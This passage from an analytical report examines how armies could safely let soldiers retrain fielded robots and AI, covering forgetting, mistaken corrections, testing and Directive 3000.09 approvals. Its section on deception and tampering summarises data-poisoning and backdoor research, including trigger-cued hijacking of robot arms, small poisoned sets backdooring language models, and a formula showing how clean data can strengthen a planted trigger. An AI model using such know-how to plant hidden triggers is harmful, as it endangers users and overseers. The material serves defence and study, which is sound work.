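Armies already learn from mistakes through after-action reviews, in which a unit discusses what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. A robot can't explain its actions in the review, so the replay has to show what it did and why.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested one way to do this. The research team included members of the Army's ground vehicle centre, but the 66 participants were civilians recruited at two universities. Each supervised two simulated ground vehicles on a search mission. A vehicle slowed at a caution sign, and at a stop sign it halted and signalled for help with text and sound. When the participant took over, that vehicle's video filled the screen. Participants also had to correct vehicles that flagged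 the wrong objects and, as a distraction, count people and equipment in pictures. At one point both vehicles met a hazard at the same time.

After the first mission, an experimenter reviewed four events with each participant. One group watched a replay that showed the vehicle's level of autonomy and the hazards around it in colour, along with the participant's own steering and button presses. Another group watched a plain screen recording. A third only heard a description. Everyone then did a second, similar mission.

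Performance improved in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The richer replay helped situation awareness more. The researchers measured this by freezing the simulation five times and asking what each vehicle was doing, why, and what it would do next. The benefit was clearest among people who started with poor awareness.

A unit without replay software can therefore probably get much of the benefit from a good conversation. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the review, because no group repeated the mission without one, and practice alone may have helped. The reviews also changed only the people. To change the vehicles too, the unit would have to save its conclusions in a form that training software can use.

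Lane and Rexwinkle want reviews to do both. They note that teams of soldiers and machines now produce data too complex for anyone to act on, and they want tools that reduce it to something soldiers understand. ARL's Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory has 14 crew stations to try this with a whole platoon. Crews there fight a human-controlled enemy, and researchers can collect and label data during the review.

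### Better understanding, same performance

*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) found only weak support for the idea that people who understand a machine better get better results from it. The 45 participants came partly from a general database and partly from the Netherlands Defence Academy, and the published results don't separate the two groups.

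Each participant worked with a simulated robot to rescue earthquake victims. The robot could sense a coming tremor and would shelter in a doorway, but it started without the information that mud would slow it down. Half the participants had to discover such abilities and limits by watching. The others also took part in learning activities in which they exchanged explanations, gave or received a specific assignment, and reflected on what had gone wrong.

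The activities improved understanding. Of the people who had done them, 78 percent correctly answered whether and how they could tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with 36 percent of the others. They also reported a higher mental load, at 9.7 on a 20-point scale compared with 6.6 for the others. But only one performance measure improved significantly. They were caught in the open by tremors 8.5 times on average, compared with about 11 for the others. They didn't avoid mud significantly better, and they didn't feel more like a team with the robot. In 2022, an earlier experiment from the same research programme also found better understanding without better team performance.

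The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since everyone rescued all the victims. Van den Bosch and colleagues also suggest that the participants were still absorbing what they had learned, and that longer training might have improved their performance.

Some misunderstandings matter a great deal for teaching. Many people in the group that learned by watching thought the robot was doing nothing when it was sheltering in a doorway. If they had been rating it, they would presumably have marked it down, and a learning robot would have given up a behaviour that kept it safe. One participant saw it cross mud and concluded that robots were allowed to. People kept inventing explanations like these for what they saw. So even if understanding does little for a team's immediate results, it can prevent bad corrections.

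Robots can also perform well when people don't fully understand what they are doing. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 real search and rescue missions, fully autonomous robots matched the scores of teams with a human member, although the robots' behaviour was not always clear to people. A soldier watching such robots might correct behaviour that was working.

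Information improved performance more directly when people had a specific decision to make. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment where people chose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. The software recommended one, and it was the wrong choice in 37 percent of the 24 scenarios. People chose better when the display added the software's reasoning and predicted outcomes to the plan itself, and their workload did not rise. In separate experiments on convoys, short explanations helped people avoid relying too heavily on the software, but superfluous detail made them perform worse. A display for teaching should therefore focus on what helps a soldier decide whether the machine needs correcting, which for the robot in the doorway would have needed only the words "sheltering: tremor expected".

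### Showing what a correction did

Soldiers who correct an agent also need to see the results of their corrections. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 studies of people working with AI and finds that most never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Such feedback helps people judge how accurate they and the AI are, and combine their own judgment with the AI's. Without it, a soldier can keep making the same bad correction and grow more confident in it.

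Lu, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Do We Learn From Each Other* that feedback from an AI, and the way designers arrange the work people share with it, can harm some people's learning. The effect depends on a person's capacity for cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of questioning a first answer. Designers should therefore test a display on a range of soldiers, including those who are poor at rating a machine.

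The display has to show separately whether the software has saved the correction, whether the robot's policy has changed, and whether the robot now behaves better, because a soldier could easily confuse the three. A light that turns green when the soldier presses a button confirms only that the correction was saved. If updating the policy takes an hour, the robot will repeat its mistake in the meantime, and a soldier who doesn't know about the delay may correct it again or conclude that the button is broken.

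Software could show a change in behaviour by replaying the saved scene with the old and new policies side by side. For the supply robot, the old version would follow at 5 metres and the new one at 15. The replay should also include a few scenes that nobody complained about. In those, the squad might see that the robot now stays 15 metres back inside buildings too, where it loses sight of the soldiers.

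## Errors and attacks that adaptation makes possible

The soldiers who taught the supply robot to keep its distance, even indoors, did nothing wrong. But any machine that people can teach may learn things they didn't intend to teach it, lose skills it had, or learn from an enemy. The unit may find it hard to tell which of these has happened.

### Losing an old skill while learning a new one

A neural network uses many of the same weights for every task. Training on new examples changes those weights, and if none of the examples come from an old task, the training does not penalize errors on that task. The network can then get worse at the old task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

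Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on physical robot arms. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and scored each task from 0 to 100. Models that each learned only one of five single-arm tasks averaged 86.9. One model that learned all five in turn averaged 31.4 at the end and scored 0 on the second task. It scored 85 on the last task, the same as the specialist model, so a unit that tested only the newest skill would have missed the loss of earlier ones.

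The usual remedy, as with recognition models, is experience replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. With replay, the average rose to 97.2. Keeping 2 percent of the demonstrations protected the old skills almost as well as keeping 20 percent, provided the software trained on them often enough. When only one training batch in 20 came from the saved demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points.

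In simulation, large models with broad earlier training forgot much less than small ones when both replayed about 2 percent of the old data, according to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). Without replay, the large models also forgot heavily, though brief retraining restored the lost skills. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests understate forgetting, partly because their tasks are so alike.

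*Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) studied forgetting in a Jackal robot that learned to predict how much its wheels would slip. The robot trained in turn on about ten minutes of driving from each of five places: an asphalt park trail, gravel, sand, a bike path and a forest. The researchers then sent it back to the park, which also had grass it had never driven on. A version trained only on the latest terrain at each stage reached its goal in two of three trials and drove onto the grass in all three.

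The researchers' own version stored no old recordings. Instead, a second network generated imitations of earlier data, and the software discarded any for which its predictions were too uncertain. The robot using this version reached the goal and avoided the grass in all three trials. In keeping its old skills, however, it adapted less closely to the gravel and sand than the version that forgot them.

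Liu, Xiao and Stone (2020), in *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation*, protected old skills on a robot with little memory. Their software kept a few examples from each earlier environment and checked every training step against them. Let *g* be the direction of change in the weights that raises the error in the new environment fastest (the gradient), and let *g*ᵢ be the same for old environment *i*. Training moves the weights against *g*. If *g* · *g*ᵢ is zero or more, a small step will not raise the old error. If it is negative for any old environment, the software replaces *g* with the closest direction whose product with every *g*ᵢ is zero or more.

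The robot also kept its original planner as a fallback. At each moment, the planner and the learned policy each generated a candidate motion, and the robot used the one that scored better.

### The right correction in the wrong place

The soldiers wanted the supply robot to keep back because of the dust. Its recordings contain their correction along with the dust, the track and the open sky, but not their reason, so training may connect the correction to any of the three.

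A sonar model that relies on sharp shadows to find mines makes the same kind of mistake, which *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) calls shortcut learning. More data helps only if it adds relevant variation. A hundred more corrections on the same track would not fix the supply robot's mistake, but a few recordings of the robot following closely indoors might.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) deliberately set up a fault of this kind. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a particular background colour. In front of the white background, which usually went with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44 percent of trials.

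The researchers then estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to success or failure in 25 test runs. They removed the harmful demonstrations and retrained the policy, which raised the success rate to 84 percent. A unit could do something similar, but it would have to run the robot about two dozen times and record the failures.

A robot can also return to its default settings in places it doesn't recognise, as the Jackal did when its confidence was low. This fallback would probably not have helped with the bookshelf, because the white background was familiar and there was no obvious reason for the robot's confidence to drop.

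### Copying a tired or mistaken teacher

A robot that copies people can copy their faults. *LOPAL* (2026) points out that even a good demonstration may contain poor stretches, and that a person's performance depends on fatigue as well as skill. This problem is separate from a rater's changing standards, because the demonstrator's faulty actions are wrong by any standard.

Takeovers, in which a person steps in to correct the robot, can also be flawed. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot through three handling tasks. Judged against a well-trained reference policy, their corrections were worse than human demonstrations. The participants also tended to step in after progress had stalled, not at the first bad move. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as similarly mixed in quality, and cites work in which a mismatch at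 the handover made the robot jerk and perform worse afterwards.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' remedy is to treat a correction as a hint. The robot receives a small bonus for doing what the person did, but its lasting estimate of what works comes only from whether it completes the task. If the bonus fed into that estimate, ordinary reinforcement learning would spread credit backwards to earlier actions, and the robot could learn to repeat the mistake that made the person step in. The bonus also loses influence as takeovers become rarer. In simulation and on real robots, the approach raised success by 10 to 50 percent over competing methods. However, somebody has to define success in a form the software can measure, which is easier for moving a box than for following a squad sensibly.

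Another defence is to inspect recordings before training. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports that their quality varies substantially between operators, and proposes assessing each recording and giving the operator feedback. Such feedback suits an army because the soldier can record the lesson again while still beside the robot.

Inspectors can reject the wrong recordings, though. In another of Agia and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin, and in the rest, the demonstrator picked it up and repositioned it first. When the researchers invisibly changed the bin's weight distribution, the robot slid it every time and always failed. Filtering the demonstrations by results raised success to at least 84 percent. Filtering for consistent, tidy demonstrations tended to remove the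 pick-up method, because it varied more. A sergeant reviewing recordings might well make the same mistake with a soldier's awkward but reliable technique.

### Machines of one type growing apart

Suppose a company has 12 identical robots and each platoon corrects its own. Ten optional corrections can be combined in 1,024 ways. A soldier who borrows a robot from another platoon may expect it to wait at a doorway when its own crew has taught it to go through. A fix that works on one robot may also fail on another because it depends on an earlier correction that only the first robot received.

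West and colleagues saw this risk in the Ukrainian units' arrangements with volunteer engineers, but report no accident from it. Armies already control changes to vehicles through engineering instructions. West and colleagues want an equivalent for autonomous systems that lets others audit changes and provides a place to test them in isolation. They also suggest a support unit could issue updates daily, much as forces change their cryptographic keys on a schedule.

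A daily update would keep the machines alike but could erase a correction that one platoon needed. One compromise is to give every machine the same core model and keep local lessons in a separate file, like the Jackal's lists of settings. The crew could then see which lessons were local and remove them before lending the robot to another crew.

Robots should share useful lessons. Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* that what one robot learns about terrain can transfer to robots that move differently. Some variety among versions may be useful, since a trick that defeats one may not defeat them all, but that is a poor reason to leave crews unsure what their robots will do.

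### Deception, tampering and capture

An enemy who knows that a unit retrains its machines on their observations can try to control what the machines observe. The unit would then unknowingly collect and label misleading examples itself. Checking who made a recording would not expose the deception, because the recording is a genuine record of a false scene. The unit can protect itself better by comparing the recording with another kind of sensor or a scout's report, and by drawing the examples for each lesson from more than one place and more than one day.

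Even genuine information can mislead when a system combines it badly. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

Tampering with the training data requires access to the recordings or to someone who supplies them. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) warns that one malicious contributor to a shared robot dataset is enough. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), researchers tampered with about 1 percent of the demonstrations and then disrupted a physical robot arm's tasks in 72 of 80 trials that contained their chosen cue.

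Keeping the share of bad data small does not guarantee safety. For language models, the number of tampered documents may matter more than their share of the training data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models of every size tested.

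Capture is a more familiar danger. A captured drone may contain its model, its settings and the old examples it keeps for replay. Those examples could reveal where the unit has been and what it has learned to look for. The captors could also test the model until they found something it missed. Lee and colleagues' method would leave no old recordings on the drone, but the network that imitates those recordings would still reveal something about them. After losing a machine, a unit should assume that the enemy knows that machine's model and consider changing the models on its other machines.

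It is unclear how well such attacks would work in war. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, created the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to find out. DARPA's *SABER* page says that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

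DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems in repeated exercises. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it is unlikely to finish before mid-2027. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models from the programme's scenarios, so the results will be of little help in assessing planning programs such as COA-GPT. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, concludes that proposals for governing military AI rarely address attacks on it.

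### Why adding clean data is not a sure remedy

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding many good recordings to a training set that might contain a few bad ones can make things worse.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but such data can carry traces of a model's behaviour to another copy of the same model. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

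They found the same pattern in a small image classifier, which is closer to target recognition. The classifier learned from 500 mislabelled digits that all carried a small white patch. On patched digits of kinds that nobody had mislabelled, it made the attacker's intended error 9.8 percent of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

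Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the tampered examples always contain both the task and the cue, so training can't tell which of them explains the odd behaviour. It mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the cue. They express this in a simple formula for how strongly the cue triggers the behaviour, from 0 to 1:

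strength = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of tampered and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the tampered ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly the original model resists linking the behaviour with the task and with the cue, respectively. If, for example, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, then 5,000 tampered examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the strength to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

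This matters for armies because replay also adds clean examples of the same task. If an enemy has tampered with pictures from one harbour, and specialists mix them with old pictures from elsewhere to prevent forgetting, the old pictures might supply the contrast that makes the tampering work. Nobody has tested this on a mine detector. The experiments used two small language models and a digit classifier. Clarke and colleagues also cite other studies in which clean data weakened tampering or made no difference.

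Giving up replay, which has much stronger evidence behind it on robots, would therefore be a mistake. But specialists can't clear a suspicious batch just because a model trained on it alone shows no harm. They have to test the model trained on the whole mixture, and even that test will miss the fault if it doesn't include the cue.

For the same reason, having several teachers offers only limited protection. If one teacher's recordings are bad and all come from a recognisable vehicle, the model might learn from the others' good recordings to misbehave only on that vehicle. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar concern about training one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. They suggest removing or standardising marks that identify the source before mixing the data, but haven't tested this. A specialist could remove an operator's name or a camera's border this way, but couldn't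 remove the shape of a harbour that appears in the recordings.

### The danger of never changing

An army could avoid all these faults by forbidding soldiers to change anything, but the enemy could then use any weakness it found against every machine of the same type. If cardboard boxes hide people from one surveillance system, they will hide people from every copy of it until the manufacturer sends an update. A captured machine is also more valuable to the enemy if all the others will stay exactly like it.

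An enemy can keep exploiting a weakness in a machine that doesn't adapt, but might also influence what an adaptive machine learns. West and colleagues make a good case that the first risk is serious, since simple tricks and new camouflage have reportedly defeated real recognition systems. The evidence for the second comes mostly from laboratories. This favours letting machines adapt, but not unsupervised. A robot that retrains every night on that day's recordings gives the enemy a daily opportunity to influence what it learns. Having someone check the recordings first delays retraining by a few hours but keeps most of the benefit.

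### Which defences have evidence behind them

| Defence | Main use | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old data | Forgetting | Physical robot arms (Zhu and colleagues) and, with generated data, a Jackal (Lee and colleagues) |
| Falling back to default behaviour | Corrections in the wrong place | A Jackal on obstacle courses, and a physical robot in three environments (Liu and colleagues) |
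| Filtering demonstrations by results | Shortcuts and bad habits | A physical robot arm (Agia and colleagues) |
| Treating takeovers as hints | Mistaken teachers | Simulated and real robots (Teegavarapu and colleagues) |
| Combining several teachers | One person's errors | Computer games, with volunteers who meant no harm |
| Removing marks of the source | Tampered data | Untested |
| Signed updates, version records and return to an earlier version | Altered updates, divergence and bad lessons | Routine in ordinary software, but apparently without a published trial on machines that soldiers retrain |

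None of the robot tests involved a fielded military system or an opponent trying to defeat the defence. The best evidence concerns accidents.

A signed update carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The robot checks the code before installing the file and rejects the file if anyone has altered it on the way. This would stop an enemy from sending a false update over a captured radio link. The robot would still install a properly signed update that contains a bad lesson, because the signature doesn't show whether the person who approved the file was right.

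Version records would help a unit trace a faulty lesson that a robot has learned. For each version, the record should list the recordings used to train it, who made them, and which machines received it. If a robot starts ignoring people in white coats, the unit can then find out when the fault began and which other robots have it.

Going back to the last good version is the quickest repair, but the unit has to know which version was good. Suppose a bad lesson entered version 12 and nobody noticed until version 17. Version 16 has the same fault, so the unit must return to version 11 and temporarily lose every useful correction made since then. Specialists can restore those corrections by retraining version 11 on the recordings they still trust. They also have to delete the bad recordings from the replay store, or the next retraining may bring the fault back.

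## Testing, approval and the law when a fielded machine changes

Before a unit uses a corrected machine, somebody has to decide that the new version is fit for service. Armies usually make this decision once. Engineers test a particular version, lawyers examine it if it is a weapon, and an official approves it. If a specialist retrains the machine's recognition model a week later, the unit has a version that nobody has tested or approved, although it looks the same and has the same name.

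Wood and Hamilton point out in *Winning by the Rules* (2026) that testing a learned model can take longer than its developer needs to build the next one. Suppose testing takes three weeks and retraining takes one. By the time the first version passes, three newer ones exist, and the army has to choose between an outdated version it has tested and the latest one, which it hasn't. Even a small change to the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so testers can't skip testing a new version just because little has changed.

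Wood and Hamilton distinguish three checks on American weapons. Testing establishes what a weapon can do and where it fails. Lawyers review whether anyone could use it lawfully. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials also decide whether the design meets Pentagon policy. All three checks draw on the same evidence, so a change that makes the test results out of date also weakens the legal review and the policy decision.

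### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to be public, and Wood and Hamilton still described the existing rules as current later that month.

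A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. The effect will depend largely on wording that the Pentagon has not yet published.

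The 2023 directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't restrict retraining unarmed robots such as a supply robot or a mine-hunting drone. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may use software to find, track and rank possible targets.

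Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the scope of the first approval. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, intended environments, targets, or the countermeasures expected from the enemy. Soldiers adapt machines for much the same reasons. The environment and the countermeasures can change even if nobody touches the software, such as when the unit moves from desert to forest or the enemy starts using better netting.

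The directive doesn't define "substantially", so a lot depends on the wording of the original approval. Suppose specialists retrain an autonomous attack drone to recognise tanks under new camouflage. If officials approved it for armoured vehicles across Europe and expected regular camouflage updates, the retrained drone probably stays within the approval. If they approved one model for tanks in open desert, the retrained drone probably falls outside it. An army that wants to adapt a weapon quickly therefore has to ask, before the weapon enters service, for an approval that allows later changes.

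Any change, however small, to a weapon after its initial operational tests must go through appropriate testing directed by the Pentagon's chief of operational testing to make sure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review.

Testers must also look for new operating states. A drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If a developer adds a fifth, such as waiting on a rooftop, testers must examine how the drone behaves in it. If the change affects how the drone can move between states, they may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system. These rules suit software with explicit modes better than they suit a neural network. Retraining the drone's recognition model would leave all four states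 in place, but the drone might switch from searching to tracking far more readily. The directive doesn't make clear how much retesting that would require.

It treats change as a danger, but it also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. Before fielding, tests must also show that the Pentagon could correct unintended behaviour in good time. A weapon that took a year to update could therefore fail the review.

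Commanders in the field have less freedom because they must use these weapons in line with the weapons' testing, certification and approval. They may not modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without specific approval. A unit could not, without that approval, change a drone that waits for an operator to choose a vehicle into one that chooses the vehicle itself, even if the change took one line of code.

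In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements. The U.S. Congress' legislative text *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets notification requirements for these waivers.

### Newer American rules, and gaps in following them

Other Pentagon rules encourage faster approval. An instruction on software that took effect in September 2026 connects operational evaluation to the automated systems developers use to build and release code, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Testing would run alongside development instead of starting when development ends. Contracts must also give the Pentagon enough rights over software and data to modify what it buys. Many units now lack those rights.

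MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any change an AI makes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A similar record would be useful for retrained recognition models, but the rule as reported covers AI that helps write software, so it would be a stretch to apply it to updating a drone's model in the field.

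A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September goes further, but only for weapons and sensors used against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.

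Under the same memo, a service may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov describes this rule as covering the same system and use case, but the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* has "the same system, configuration and use case". The word "configuration" could matter a great deal for an adaptive machine. A jammer with a new frequency setting is the same system with the same use, but arguably a different configuration, so a cautious official might order a new review. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

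Faster approval makes it more important to monitor the machine after deployment, and the Pentagon's record on this is uneven. The directive requires monitoring to identify when a change in a weapon or its surroundings calls for more testing. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only a small share of more than 300 projects. But the office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

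### Approved limits

West and colleagues report that an Australian tactical team that finds a fault in a model typically can't change the system without triggering several stages of certification. Emergency purchasing routes exist, but there is no standing process for small software changes in the field. They want the army to approve a range of changes in advance, so that a unit can make any change within that range without new certification.

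These approved limits might specify which types of model a unit may install, which inputs the model may use, and how far mission settings may change. Authorised people would make the changes, test them in a local simulation, keep auditable records, and release the update within 24 to 72 hours. Contracts would have to require software built in separate layers, so that replacing the recognition model doesn't require recertifying the brakes. West and colleagues report no trial of this proposal.

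Air forces set a precedent for changing fielded machines when they update the libraries of radar signatures on their electronic warfare aircraft in or near the theatre of operations. An engineer can read a new entry in such a library and see what it will match, but nobody can read a retrained network's weights that way. An army would therefore have to rely much more on tests of the network's behaviour.

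Approved limits would be of little use without some ranking of changes by risk, which West and colleagues don't provide. The table below gives one possible scheme, for a ground robot at the top and an armed drone at the bottom.

| Change | What could go wrong | Who might release it | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower top speed, within the tested range | Late deliveries | Operator | Earlier tests |
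| Smaller distance from obstacles or people | Collisions | Unit commander, down to a fixed minimum | A short local trial |
| New driving policy learned from takeovers | Collisions in places nobody tested | Unit commander, on a specialist's advice | Simulation and regression tests |
| Recognition model retrained on new camouflage, with the same types of target | Attacks on the wrong objects | A test authority outside the unit | New labelled pictures, regression tests and field trials |
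| New type of target | Attacks that the first legal review never considered | The officials who approved the weapon | New tests and a new legal review |
| Letting the weapon choose its own targets | Attacks that no operator intended | Senior officials | A full review, as for a new weapon |

The table ranks changes by the harm they could do, which may have little to do with how much of the software they alter. The alarm threshold on a recognition model, for example, is a single number. West and colleagues mention raising a system's sensitivity in dangerous periods as a change that operators should be able to make. That is reasonable for a camera watching a fence, but on a weapon that attacks whatever it detects, the same adjustment changes what the weapon attacks, so it belongs in the lower half of the table.

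Small changes can also add up. If each update may raise a robot's top speed by 5 percent over the previous version, the robot could be almost twice as fast after 14 updates without any update exceeding the limit. Limits should therefore apply to the total change since the version the testers approved. For a neural network, specialists could compare each update's decisions with the approved version's on a fixed set of scenes.

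Wood and Hamilton would start review earlier and run it continuously alongside development. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, who could comment on a design, at the company's discretion, while engineers can still change it easily. This should help with versions the developer makes, but it would help less with changes a crew makes to its own robot at the front, unless the advisers also got the company to build in sensible limits.

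### Checking that nothing else broke

In regression testing, comparing only the total scores of the old and new versions can hide new faults. Suppose the old version of a driving policy fails 20 of 1,000 test scenes and the new one fails 12. The new version may have fixed 15 of the old failures and added seven new ones. If all seven new failures occur in scenes with people lying on the ground, no commander should accept the new version.

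Testers therefore need a list of scenes that every version must pass, whatever its average score. For the supply robot, these might include stopping on command, staying out of forbidden areas and avoiding a casualty on the track. If a robot's behaviour varies from run to run, testers should run each scene several times, because a single pass may be luck.

Each fault found in the field should become another scene, so the collection will take longer to run as it grows. A unit with only one night could run the must-pass scenes and those most closely related to the change, and leave the rest to a laboratory. The unit should also keep some scenes from whoever trains the model, as with the test pictures for a recognition model.

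The type of machine affects how far recordings can replace new trials. Specialists can run thousands of stored pictures through a new version of a recognition model in minutes, because the model's answer doesn't alter the next picture. But a driving policy's actions determine what the robot meets next. If the new policy turns left where the old one turned right, the recording can't show what would have happened, so the tester needs a simulation or a real robot.

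### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes a run of trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough trials to make this chance 5 percent or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1 percent. At five minutes per trial, run one after another, the first set would take about 25 hours and the second about 10 days.

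Neither result is especially strict. At a 1 percent failure rate, a fleet that makes 50 trips a day would have a failure every two days on average, and at 0.1 percent it would have one every 20 days. Those rates might be tolerable if a failure means a robot stuck in a ditch, but not if it means an attack on the wrong vehicle.

The deadlines that West and colleagues propose leave little time for such testing. A 72-hour update might allow 12 hours to collect and label examples, 12 to retrain the model, 36 to test it, and 12 to approve and install it. The 299 trials would fit in the 36 hours of testing, but the 2,995 would not. With a 24-hour deadline, running even the 299 trials one at a time would take longer than the whole update.

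The calculation also assumes that the robot never fails during the test. If it fails once, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the 1 percent claim, or about 39 hours. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

A unit under pressure might instead discard the failed version, retrain and test again. A version with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of a clean run. If specialists try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. The records should therefore list the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

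Simulation can eliminate most of the waiting. Fifty computers would finish 2,995 five-minute trials in five hours, even at real-time speed. But those trials only show how often the machine fails in the simulation. If the simulation has no dust, a robot that can't see in dust can pass every trial. Testers need some physical tests to check whether the simulation matches the real world, and should concentrate them on conditions that the simulation handles badly.

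The trials also have to resemble the conditions the robot will work in. Suppose a robot makes 5 percent of its trips on wet nights, fails one in five of those, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1 percent, but it would pass every daytime trial. Also, 299 runs down the same track are not 299 independent trials, because the robot will probably succeed or fail for the same reason each time.

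Earlier evidence can help if the change affects only part of the machine's behaviour. The Jackal's software could load separate settings for different kinds of place. If a unit changed only the settings for narrow passages, and passages made up a tenth of its trips, a failure rate below 1 percent there would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The unit could show this with 299 trials in passages instead of 2,995 everywhere, but it would also have to check that the robot doesn't load the passage settings anywhere else. This approach doesn't work after retraining a whole network, because the same weights affect the robot's behaviour everywhere.

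Random trials, however many are run, can't show how a machine will perform against an enemy who looks for the conditions in which it does worst and then recreates them. Directive 3000.09 requires testing against adaptive opponents for this reason. A small team that spends a day trying to fool the new version may find a fault that thousands of ordinary trials would miss, although the team can't estimate the risk as a percentage.

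### When a learned change makes a new weapon

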